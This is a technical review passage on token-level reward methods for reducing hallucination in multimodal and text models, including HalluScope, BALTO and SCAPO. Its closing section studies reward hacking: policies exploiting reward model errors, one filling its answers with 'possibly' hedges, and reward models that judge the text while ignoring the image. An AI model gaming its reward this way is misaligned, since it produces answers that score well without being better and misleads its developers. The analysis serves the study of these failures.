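Take the earlier cat response, with three errors: "blue", "in its mouth" and "television". If one counts words as tokens and the detector gets every type right, the rewards are:

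| What the detector marks | Average overlap | Count term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three errors exactly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "blue couch" instead of "blue" | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| The three errors and one true span | 1 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| The three errors and three true spans | 1 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Only "blue" and "in its mouth" | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Missing an error is penalized more here than adding a false alarm, which somewhat favors flagging uncertain cases. This suits a tool that helps people find mistakes, but in a dense reward for a policy that rarely hallucinates, it could make false alarms outnumber correct flags.

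Both parts of the reward also divide by $m$, so they are undefined for a response without hallucinations. The labelling process inserts or looks for errors in every response, which suggests that HalluScope was trained on little text without hallucinations.

Jin and colleagues tested each part of the reward by removing it. Without the classification reward, the main location score fell by about 3 points. Without the detection reward, the type scores fell by 13 and 19 points. Learning to locate and classify errors together seems to help with both tasks, which is an argument for a shared model over FGAIF's separate ones. The drop in the type scores is less clear evidence, because removing the detection reward also removed the count term.

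### How well HalluScope locates errors

For location, Jin and colleagues used MHALO, a benchmark with 2,000 examples from four sources. F1-M gives partial credit when a marked span overlaps a labelled one. F1-IoU is stricter and counts a match only if the IoU is at least 0.5. The 8-billion-parameter HalluScope averaged 64.03 and 57.57:

| Source | HalluScope F1-M | HalluScope F1-IoU | Gemini 3 Pro F1-M | Gemini 3 Pro F1-IoU |
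|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-HalDetect (image descriptions) | 47.24 | 45.31 | 48.37 | 41.61 |
| RLHF-V (image descriptions and questions) | 55.17 | 43.66 | 50.71 | 40.68 |
| Geo170K (geometry) | 74.65 | 67.05 | 63.14 | 46.96 |
| MathV360K (visual mathematics) | 79.06 | 74.26 | 72.20 | 62.13 |
| Average | 64.03 | 57.57 | 58.61 | 47.84 |

Before this training, the same Qwen3-VL model averaged 36.86 and 30.43. The best general model in the comparison, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 59.32 and 48.58.

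The averages overstate how well HalluScope detects errors in image descriptions, because half of the benchmark is mathematics. On the other half, its F1-IoU is about 44. If it marked as many spans as the labels contain, fewer than half would match a labelled error. HalluScope's training data also came partly from the same four sources as the benchmark. Jin and colleagues removed overlapping examples, but HalluScope could still learn where each dataset's error labels usually begin and end. Gemini had no such training, so some of the difference between their scores may come from HalluScope's familiarity with how the datasets were labelled.

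### How well HalluScope classifies them

On HalluScope's own test set, the 8-billion-parameter version scored a macro F1 of 51.66 and a micro F1 of 59.60 at classifying hallucinations by type. Macro F1 weights the 12 types equally, while micro F1 pools all the spans, so common types count for more. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.14 and 53.14. It had also made the reference labels, but it had the correct answers when it did so and had inserted many of the errors itself.

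HalluScope's scores vary widely by hallucination type. It scored 59.5 on faulty logic and 56.5 on spatial relations, but only 15.8 on miscalculations, where GPT-5 scored 63.7. HalluScope scored zero on misunderstood questions, which made up 0.34% of the spans in its training data.

HalLoc, an independent benchmark of captions, uses nearly the same three types as FGAIF. Jin and colleagues merged their 12 types to fit it:

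| Type of error | Found | Found and correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| Attribute | 86.8% | 57.8% |
| Relationship | 87.7% | 59.8% |
| All | 89.1% | 71.0% |

HalluScope gave the wrong type to about a third of the attribute and relationship errors it found. In a method that weights each type separately, such mistakes would apply the wrong weight to a real error. The mistakes would matter much less if all the weights were equal, because the policy would still get a penalty in the right place. The "found" column appears to measure only the share of hallucinations detected, so it doesn't show how often HalluScope flagged true text.

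### Diagnosis as advice

Jin and colleagues also tested whether HalluScope's diagnoses help models correct their answers. HalluScope wrote a short explanation of what was wrong, why, and how to fix it. The answering model received this explanation in its prompt and tried again, for up to four rounds. The explanations weren't used as rewards, and the answering model's weights didn't change.

Accuracy on the 733 test questions rose from 68.76% to 81.17% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and from 33.02% to 50.34% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Much of Qwen's gain didn't need a diagnosis:

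| Feedback to Qwen3-VL | Accuracy after four rounds |
|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 68.76% |
| "Your answer was incorrect" | 76.81% |
| Location of the errors | 77.63% |
| Location and type | 79.40% |
| Full explanation | 81.17% |

Telling the model that it was wrong accounted for about 8 points of the 12.4-point gain. Adding the location contributed less than one point, or about six questions, while the type and the explanation contributed 1.8 points each. The paper describes giving feedback on incorrect answers. If only those answers got another attempt, part of the gain came from knowing which ones were wrong. In a multiple-choice question, knowing that an answer is wrong is enough to rule out an option.

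On AMBER's image descriptions, the share of LLaVA-1.5 responses with a hallucinated object fell from 33.3% to 20.5%, and the share of objects mentioned did not drop. For Qwen3-VL, the hallucination rate fell only from 54.2% to 52.9%. HalluScope started from that same Qwen model, so it may have trouble detecting what Qwen missed. Telling Qwen only that its answer was wrong increased its rate to 64.4%.

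### PSRD: a small detector that works during generation

A less accurate detector can be enough if it only has to choose between alternatives. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents PSRD, which checks a response phrase by phrase as the model writes it. Its reward model is a fine-tuned CLIP that measures how closely a phrase matches the image. If the match is too weak, PSRD tries other first words for the phrase and, if necessary, adjusts the word probabilities more strongly. The reward model was trained on a vision-language model's judgements of its own phrases, weighted by that model's confidence.

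The reward model's accuracy was 80.5% on a test built from AMBER and 72.0% on M-HalDetect, compared with 75.0% and 68.9% for ordinary CLIP. The paper's precision and recall are harder to use because one row implies that the more common class made up about 87% of the AMBER test, while another implies 78% for the same data. If 87% is correct, always choosing the more common class would have been more accurate than the reward model.

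PSRD nevertheless lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's AMBER responses with a hallucinated object from 36.4% to 20.1%, while the share of objects mentioned fell from 51.0% to 48.2%. PSRD compares several versions of one phrase for the same image, so a reward model that scores all of them too high or too low can still pick the best. The model that writes the text never trains on these scores, as in best-of-n selection, so it can't learn to exploit them. However, PSRD makes every response slower to generate. At its strictest setting, it took about four times as long as M3ID, another method that corrects text during generation.

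## BALTO: balancing penalties and rewards between tokens

Once a detector has marked the false words in a response, training needs a rule for how strongly to penalise them and whether to reward the true ones. FGAIF only penalises. *BALTO* (balanced token-level policy optimisation; Li, Guo and colleagues, June 2026) also gives the true words in a faulty response a small reward that exactly offsets the penalties. Li and colleagues tested it on text answers based on supplied documents, not on images, so a hallucination here is a claim that the documents don't support.

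### How GRPO spreads one score over a response

BALTO builds on GRPO, with which Jin and colleagues trained HalluScope. GRPO is a variant of PPO without the value function, which is usually a network as large as the policy, so removing it saves a lot of memory and computation. GRPO estimates the expected reward by sampling a group of $K$ responses to the same prompt and comparing their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$. The advantage of response $i$ is

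$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

and every token in the response gets this same advantage in PPO's clipped objective. Suppose a response earns 1 if it has no hallucination and 0 otherwise, and two of eight responses have none. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every token in the two clean responses gets +1.73 and every token in the other six gets −0.58. If all eight contain a hallucination, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

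A pilot study in the BALTO paper illustrates why this is a poor fit for hallucinations. Qwen3-8B, an open language model, answered questions from FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions with source documents. On average, only 2.77% of the tokens in a response were hallucinated, but 94.7% of the groups of eight responses contained at least one with a hallucination. In a response of 200 tokens, five or six would be hallucinated, and GRPO would penalise the other 194 or so just as much.

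### Two earlier attempts

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) kept GRPO but let a verifier change the sign of the advantage for individual sentences. Their method, FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation), splits a model's reasoning into sentences. A language model checks whether evidence such as a Wikipedia passage supports each sentence, contradicts it or is neutral. The response's reward depends on these verdicts and on whether the final answer is right. If the response's advantage is −0.58, supported sentences get +0.58, while contradicted and neutral sentences keep −0.58. If the advantage is +1.73, only contradicted sentences change sign.

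FSPO therefore pushes each checked sentence in the right direction, but the size of the push still depends on how the whole response compares with the others in its group. The same false sentence gets −1.73 in a good response and −0.58 in a mediocre one.

RLFH, from *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), uses PPO instead. Its token rewards come from the policy's own assessments of its statements. Li and colleagues object that fixed rewards of this kind can favour long answers full of safe facts.

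### The balancing rule

BALTO's evaluator, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, lists the checkable claims in each response and compares them with the documents. If a claim is false, it quotes the shortest part that is wrong. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", that could be "11.4%". A matching program then finds the tokens in the quoted text. If the evaluator can't isolate the error, the whole claim counts as hallucinated.

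Each token falls into one of three groups: hallucinated, faithful (part of a supported claim) or neutral. Neutral tokens include the correct words around an error, such as "total revenue" in the example. With $N^-$ hallucinated and $N^+$ faithful tokens in a response, the advantages are

$$A_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if token } t \text{ is hallucinated}\\[2pt] N^-/N^+ & \text{if token } t \text{ is faithful}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if token } t \text{ is neutral}\end{cases}$$

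A response with 4 hallucinated and 40 faithful tokens gives each faithful token $4/40=0.1$. The penalties add up to −4 and the rewards to +4. Two simpler rules don't balance:

| Rule | Each hallucinated token | Each faithful token | Total | Total with 20 more faithful tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | −1 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Fixed bonus | −1 | +1 | +36 | +56 |
| BALTO | −1 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |

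With penalties only, the policy becomes less likely to write "11.4%", but it has no incentive to give the right figure rather than use a vague phrase or end the answer early. As with FGAIF, the safest course is to make fewer claims. A fixed bonus encourages more claims because it rewards every supported one, even if the question didn't call for it. The policy can then increase its reward by copying facts from the documents, as it did in Fine-Grained RLHF. Under BALTO, the only effect of adding 20 faithful tokens is to lower the reward for each faithful token from 0.1 to 0.067.

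For the same reason, BALTO gives every token in a response without hallucinations an advantage of zero. Rewarding these tokens would encourage the policy to add safe but redundant claims. The drawback is that BALTO never learns directly from the policy's best responses. A correct sentence gets +0.1 only if the response contains an error elsewhere. If three of eight responses are entirely correct, GRPO reinforces them, whereas BALTO can make them more likely only through updates on the other five.

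BALTO still samples eight responses per prompt but doesn't compare them, since each advantage depends only on the token counts within one response. It also divides each response's update by its number of factual tokens (hallucinated plus faithful). Extra faithful tokens therefore can't raise the total above zero, but they weaken the penalty on each error. In a response with four hallucinated tokens, each has a weight of 1/44 if there are 40 faithful tokens and 1/64 if there are 60.

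### The variance theorem

Li and colleagues also argue that BALTO makes training more stable. For each token, the gradient $g_t$ is the change in the policy's weights that would raise the token's log-probability fastest. GRPO's basic update sums $A\,g_t$ over all $T$ tokens of a response, and BALTO's sums $A_t\,g_t$. The theorem compares how much these sums vary by chance when the reward and token labels are fixed.

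It makes two assumptions. All token gradients have the same covariance, apart from how strongly they correlate with one another, and the average correlation between pairs of tokens is not negative. With $\sigma^2$ as the variance of one token's gradient, the result is

$$V_{\text{GRPO}}\ge T\sigma^2,\qquad V_{\text{BALTO}}\le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big]\sigma^2$$

The first bound holds because GRPO gives all $T$ tokens the same advantage, whose square averages 1. The second holds because the variance of a weighted sum can't exceed $\sigma^2$ times the square of the total absolute weight. BALTO's penalties and rewards each add up to $N^-$ in absolute value, so that total is $2N^-$. BALTO is certain to have lower variance than GRPO if $4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2]<T$. With 4 hallucinated tokens in every response, this holds for responses longer than 64 tokens.

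The condition gets harder to meet as responses grow, because it squares the number of hallucinated tokens but not the length. If 2.77% of the tokens in every response were hallucinated, the pilot study's average, the guarantee would hold only up to about 326 tokens. That limit would be lower if the number of hallucinated tokens varied between responses.

The first assumption is also unrealistic. A token with probability near 1 under the policy usually has a much smaller gradient than a less likely token. If hallucinated tokens tend to be the less likely ones, BALTO puts its largest weights on the noisiest gradients.

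The bounds also leave out clipping and the division by length, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. For a response of 200 tokens, of which 4 are hallucinated and 40 faithful, GRPO divides its update by 200 and BALTO divides by 44. Including these divisions lowers the lower bound for GRPO to $0.005\sigma^2$ and the upper bound for BALTO to $0.033\sigma^2$, so the theorem no longer establishes which method's update varies less.

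In training on RAGTruth, one of the three test collections, BALTO's gradients had a much smaller average size than GRPO's (0.020 compared with 0.145 to 0.214). But low variance partly reflects small updates, which can reduce variance without improving the policy. The speed of improvement is better evidence, and the paper's training curves show BALTO improving faster than GRPO early on.

According to a second theorem, GRPO's penalty for a rare hallucinated response grows without limit as the policy approaches perfection, while BALTO's advantages stay between −1 and 1. In a group of eight, however, GRPO's largest possible penalty is −2.65, which occurs when only one response is bad. BALTO's bounds hold only if a response has at least as many faithful tokens as hallucinated ones. With 8 hallucinated and 2 faithful tokens, each faithful token would get an advantage of +4.

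### Results on three collections

Besides FinLLM-Eval, Li and colleagues used RAGTruth, which covers several kinds of document-based tasks, and ConFiQA, whose documents contain deliberate factual errors. On ConFiQA, a faithful answer repeats the document's false claim.

Faithfulness is the share of responses in which the evaluator finds no hallucinated claim. Informativeness is the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's response to the same question. The Q-Score multiplies the two. Each cell of this table gives faithfulness, informativeness and Q-Score, in percent:

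| Model and training | ConFiQA | FinLLM-Eval | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 68.2 / 100 / 68.2 | 34.6 / 100 / 34.6 | 40.4 / 100 / 40.4 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 92.8 / 93.5 / 86.8 | 90.2 / 39.1 / 35.3 | 89.8 / 55.6 / 49.9 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 94.5 / 95.2 / 90.0 | 91.7 / 51.1 / 46.9 | 92.0 / 73.8 / 67.9 |
| FSPO | 94.8 / 97.3 / 92.2 | 59.4 / 82.0 / 48.7 | 73.1 / 84.9 / 62.1 |
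| BALTO | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 80.3 / 100 / 80.3 | 57.1 / 100 / 57.1 | 62.2 / 100 / 62.2 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 97.8 / 96.3 / 94.2 | 82.0 / 23.3 / 19.1 | 89.8 / 21.3 / 19.1 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 88.0 / 92.8 / 81.7 | 78.2 / 43.6 / 34.1 | 93.1 / 50.9 / 47.4 |
| FSPO | 95.8 / 98.5 / 94.4 | 77.4 / 42.9 / 33.2 | 87.3 / 57.3 / 50.0 |
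| BALTO | 99.0 / 96.2 / 95.2 | 88.7 / 42.1 / 37.3 | 94.0 / 56.7 / 53.3 |

BALTO is the most faithful in all six comparisons and has the best Q-Score of the trained models, but some of its leads are tiny. The percentages for FinLLM-Eval are consistent with a test of 133 questions. If the test has that many, the 8-billion-parameter model beats the better GRPO version by one response in faithfulness and nine in informativeness.

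Every method gave the 4-billion-parameter model a lower Q-Score on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval than the untrained model had. With BALTO, the score fell from 62.2 to 53.3 on RAGTruth and from 57.1 to 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval. Balancing limits the loss of content but doesn't prevent it. The metric overstates this loss somewhat, because it counts claims whether or not they are true. A response that drops one false claim and keeps everything else scores zero for informativeness.

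The same evaluator supplied the training signal and measured faithfulness, so independent checks matter. BALTO won most pairwise comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V3.2, but on FinLLM-Eval the smaller model trained with GRPO, using the share of correct claims as the reward, won 57.7% of them. On another collection, MT-RAG, BALTO's answers overlapped most with the reference answers.

ConFiQA also has a rule-based accuracy score, computed without a model. It subtracts the share of responses that match the real-world answer from the share that match the document's answer, then rescales the result so that 50 means the two are equal. BALTO raised the larger model's score from 70.6 to 80.2. The smaller model scored only 38.6, so its responses matched the real-world answer more often than the document's, by about 23 percentage points. Yet the evaluator judged 99.0% of those responses faithful. This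 disagreement is large enough to matter, even though the rules may misclassify responses that mention both answers.

The experiment also compares reinforcement learning with DPO using the same detector. To make the DPO pairs, the evaluator found and corrected errors in the untrained model's responses. On RAGTruth, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 52.4% faithfulness with DPO, compared with 92.0% with GRPO when the reward was the share of correct claims. DPO also reduced the model's informativeness to 11.6%. The comparison is clearer than in any of the image studies, but it uses only one set of DPO pairs, without the fresh rounds that helped *RLAIF-V*.

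### What happens without the balance

Li and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter model with other rewards for faithful tokens. These are the results for faithfulness and informativeness:

| Reward per faithful token | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |
| 0 (penalties only) | 91.3 / 92.2 | 86.0 / 64.0 | 78.2 / 36.1 |
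| 0.3 | 84.0 / 93.2 | 56.0 / 81.3 | 40.6 / 62.4 |
| 1 | 76.3 / 90.2 | 72.2 / 89.8 | 49.6 / 77.4 |

The penalties-only version is closest to FGAIF. It made fewer claims, as expected, but it also hallucinated in more of its responses than the balanced version. A fixed reward produced far more hallucinated responses, and more claims on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. A reward of 0.3 led to worse faithfulness than a reward of 1 on those two collections, so the pattern isn't entirely regular. The paper gives one result per setting, so chance may explain some of these differences.

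On FinLLM-Eval, halving the balanced reward lowered the Q-Score from 53.6 to 38.0, and doubling it lowered the score to 48.8. Penalising the whole false claim instead of only the wrong words lowered the score to 38.6.

Li and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the labels. The Q-Score fell to 48.7 when they ignored 20% of the hallucinated tokens, and to 33.2 when they marked 20% of the faithful tokens as hallucinated. They conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses, but the two changes introduce very different numbers of errors. In a response with 4 hallucinated and 40 faithful tokens, the first removes about one correct penalty and the second adds eight false ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one false alarm is worse than one miss. Faithfulness still rose from 34.6% to 76.5% with the false alarms, which shows that a policy can learn even when most of the flags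 are wrong.

### How reliable the evaluator is

People checked the evaluator's work on 90 responses, 30 from each collection:

| Step | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Judging which are hallucinated | 81.3% | 92.4% |
| Locating the wrong words | 94.6% | 89.8% |

Nearly one in five claims that the evaluator labeled as hallucinated were not. The last row covers only false claims that the evaluator correctly identified, so the errors accumulate across steps. If false claims are as easy to find as true ones and the steps fail independently, the penalties reach about 74% of the wrong words ($0.888\times0.924\times0.898$).

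This evaluator has an easier task than FGAIF's verifier because it compares text with text. Like RLFH, BALTO also checks new responses throughout training. Computing rewards took about 32% of each training step, although locating the wrong words took only about 1% of the step. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* criticizes methods such as FSPO and RLFH for depending largely on external knowledge to detect errors. BALTO has the same limitation, since its evaluator needs documents to check responses against.

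### Token-level credit on images

Most recent methods that divide credit between tokens on image tasks don't use hallucination labels. They start with a reward for the correct final answer, then use the policy's own probabilities to estimate which tokens mattered.

Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, measure two things for each token. Visual dependency is the KL divergence between the policy's predictions with the full image and with 60% of the image masked. Entropy measures how uncertain the policy was about the next token. For every token that appears in the correct responses to a question, their method, TPAE, works out the usual range of these two values. A token in any response gets a penalty if its own values lie too far outside that range:

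$$\hat A_t=A_i+\text{sigmoid}\big(\min(0,\;3.03-M_t)\big)-0.5$$

Here $A_i$ is the GRPO advantage, and $M_t$ is the distance from the average in correct responses, measured roughly in standard deviations. A distance of 4.03 adds a penalty of −0.23, and the penalty never goes below −0.5.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged 47.6% accuracy with TPAE on seven tests of mathematical and general reasoning, compared with 43.9% with GRPO alone. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL averaged 60.6%, compared with 58.3%. None of these tests measures hallucination directly.

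People also examined 200 unusual tokens from incorrect responses and classified 68.5% as perception errors. This suggests that the signal often falls on real mistakes, but the sample included no ordinary tokens from the same responses for comparison. TPAE can also miss invented objects, because a token that never occurs in a correct response has no usual range and so gets no penalty. If the policy mentions a television and no correct response does, "television" keeps the advantage of the response as a whole.

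Several other methods use similar signals. *PRPO* (2026) and *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) give more credit to tokens that depend on the image, and *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses visual similarity. For questions about several images, *ASTERISM* (2026) shifts credit towards tokens that no single image explains. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) derives token credit from the model's own predictions when the model is given extra information, while the reward for the answer still determines the direction of the update.

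However, a token that depends on the image can still be wrong. For example, a blurred shape can make "television" more likely when there is no television. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) sorts tokens by how the image affects them and finds that most mentioned objects, real or hallucinated, are in tokens the image barely affects. Training that emphasised image-positive tokens, the group most associated with extracting useful information from the image, improved object recognition but also increased hallucination.

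### Rewards based on what the image shows

Some methods check the content of a description but don't assign credit to its individual parts. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) proposes one minus CHAIR$_i$ as the reward, a single score per caption. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) separates hallucinated claims, missing facts and correct extra details, then combines them into one score. It also reports that overall quality scores can reduce hallucination by making captions less complete.

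*SD-GRPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does assign credit to segments. It compares each segment with the corresponding segment in the group's other responses, such as the descriptions of the third of five pictures. It scores segments by their similarity to a human-written reference rather than by hallucination labels. This improved captions of unrelated pictures by 1.2 to 2.8 points on a text-similarity measure. For the related parts of scientific figures, an equal mix of segment and whole-response advantages worked better than either alone.

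The closest image counterpart to BALTO is SCAPO, from *Beyond Saying Less* by Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They labelled 5,000 MSCOCO photographs for whether each of 160 kinds of object was present. During training, a program looks up the objects in each sub-sentence. A sub-sentence receives a penalty if it mentions any absent object, and a separate penalty if it mentions no listed object. Otherwise it earns a reward, mainly for objects that the response hasn't mentioned before. Every token in the sub-sentence gets this score as its advantage, so a later error can't lead to a penalty for an earlier true statement, as it can in FGAIF. In the cat response, assuming the list includes all four objects, the television would bring a penalty. The blue couch and the remote control in the cat's mouth would earn rewards, because SCAPO checks only whether objects are present.

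The results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, in percent, show that most of the gain was in completeness:

| Test | Hallucinated objects, before and after | Objects mentioned, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 4.9 → 4.8 | 64.0 → 73.2 |
| MSCOCO, original labels | 15.1 → 13.4 | 64.3 → 73.7 |
| MSCOCO, new labels | 11.8 → 9.4 | 50.5 → 69.6 |

Whole-response rewards did worse. When training penalised only the response's hallucination rate, that rate fell to 4%, but the share of objects mentioned also fell sharply. When training rewarded a combination of accuracy and completeness, the hallucination rate rose to 17%. These results agree with BALTO's on text, where GRPO also made responses less informative.

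The checks on SCAPO's labels could miss errors for rare objects. Qwen3.6-27B made the labels, and people checked 30 random photographs for each kind of object, repeating the process until a sample had no errors. But 76 of the 160 objects appear in fewer than 100 of the 5,000 photographs. For these, a random sample of 30 would more often than not contain no photograph with the object, so it couldn't show whether the model had overlooked any. If the model had overlooked an object, SCAPO would penalise a true statement that the object was there.

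Results from the two methods also suggest different segment sizes. BALTO worked best when the penalty covered only the wrong words. Long and colleagues found that assigning credit to individual objects made training unstable and increased hallucination, while sub-sentences worked well. BALTO's rewards cover all the words of a supported claim, not just object names, which may help keep sentences coherent. Nobody has yet tested BALTO's balancing rule on image descriptions, so it is unknown whether narrow penalties would work there too.

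## How a policy exploits the errors of its reward models

BALTO and SCAPO divide rewards differently among the parts of a response, but a policy can still raise its total reward by exploiting errors in the scores. All the reward models described so far make such errors, and reinforcement learning tends to amplify them.

### Why the errors don't cancel out

A reward model overrates some responses and underrates others. These errors do not average out, because a trained reward model is a fixed function that makes the same mistake whenever it scores the same text. Training a policy on its scores also makes overrated text more common.

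Suppose two captions are equally good, but the reward model scores one 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low. At first the policy writes each of them half the time, so the average error is zero. Once training has led the policy to write the overrated caption 90% of the time, the average error is +0.08, and the average score has risen by that amount although the captions are no better.

The size of this effect follows from the exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, from which DPO is derived. The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales. If two equally good captions differ by 0.2 in score, the odds between them shift by a factor of $e^{0.2/\beta}$, which is 7.4 when $\beta=0.1$.

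### The experiment with a "gold" reward model

Researchers would normally need human judgements throughout training to see when a rising score stops meaning better responses, and those judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of text responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against a proxy using either PPO or best-of-n selection. Because the gold model could score any response, they could track both the gold and proxy scores during optimisation.

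The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much the policy gains early on, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. This $\beta$ is not the KL weight. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, it peaks at $d=2.7$ with a gain of 1.36, and the gain falls to zero by $d=7.4$.

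Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then tested it with up to 60,000, and its prediction held. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows very slowly, as $\log n-(n-1)/n$. It is about 3.2 for the best of 64, M-HalDetect's largest setting, and only 10 for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods.

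Larger proxy reward models and more training data both reduced overoptimisation. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's. The researchers compared only two policy sizes.

Random noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of zero, then the expected gold score of a response with proxy score $\hat x$ is

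$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

where $X$ is the gold score and $Z$ the noise. If the two vary equally, half of any rise in the proxy score is real. The gold score disappoints, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

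In FGAIF, the verifier serves as the gold model, and the three reward models are the proxies. But the verifier's judgments can also differ from what the photograph shows, so FGAIF's policy could become worse at describing images even if its reward models matched the verifier perfectly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out a similar gap between the labels and what people want.

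DPO doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. This partly answers the question the original DPO paper left open. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect, so developers can't use the curves to work out how many labels they need.

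### Differences that don't matter

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys later evidence and proposes a general explanation. A reward model compresses many qualities into one number, so very different responses can get the same score, and training favours whichever is easiest to produce. According to the paper, a reward based on AI feedback also misses the errors that the labelling model misses. This explanation organises known cases well, but it doesn't predict when a particular run will go wrong. The paper calls an eventual decline in quality a structural guarantee, but a short run can end while quality is still rising.

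The survey also describes reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These models did better on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when developers used the models to train a policy.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, offer one reason why test accuracy is a poor guide. Most tests ask whether a reward model puts the better of two responses first, but not whether it treats equally good responses alike. With $u$ as true quality and $\epsilon$ as a difference too small to matter, they measure both:

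$$\text{discrimination}=P\big(r(a)>r(b)+\epsilon\mid u(a)>u(b)\big)$$

$$\text{specificity}=P\big(|r(a)-r(b)|\le\epsilon\mid u(a)=u(b)\big)$$

A reward model with low specificity is oversensitive, meaning it can give very different scores to answers that are equally correct. When the prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, the reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won titles. Jack Sock, who had not, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. Four popular reward models had discrimination between 93% and 99%, but specificity of only 35% to 45%.

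A policy can learn from these meaningless differences. Viswanathan and colleagues built preference data in which 80% of the pairs rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". The policy first got better at the task, then worse as it filled its answers with hedges. It initially answered one riddle with a casino, "possibly a nightclub", but later in training nearly every sentence contained "possibly". When only 10% of the pairs rewarded hedging, the harm was milder.

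They address this by making the scores coarser. They run the reward model four times with small random parts of it switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, to estimate how uncertain each score is. They then group responses whose scores are probably close and give all responses in a group the same whole-number reward. Compared with using the raw scores, this improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and never worsened it by that much. However, this test is lenient. In one setting, average accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, dropped from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of three runs collapsed, which made the standard deviation so large that the drop counted as no change.

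FGAIF does not define a score, and the definition affects what the policy can exploit. If the score is the probability of a hallucination, a true segment at 0.01 receives a slightly higher reward than an equally true one at 0.05, and the policy can learn to prefer the first wording. If the score is the predicted label, both segments receive the same reward, which removes this incentive but also gives the policy no credit for a partial improvement.

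### Reward models that judge from the text alone

Reward models for images can also fail by ignoring the image. According to *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), they learn text-only shortcuts that work only on data like their training data. The paper exposes these shortcuts by removing the images from the preference data before training, or from the test set afterwards. A reward model that still does well without images must be relying on the text.

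A reward model could learn such a shortcut from FGAIF's labels. If the starting policy often mentioned televisions that weren't in the photograph, the reward model could match many existence labels by flagging the word "television" without using the photograph. This would work until the policy mentioned only real televisions, when the same rule would penalise true statements. Jing and Du could have tested for this by pairing each description with the wrong photograph. If the scores barely changed, the reward models were judging the text.

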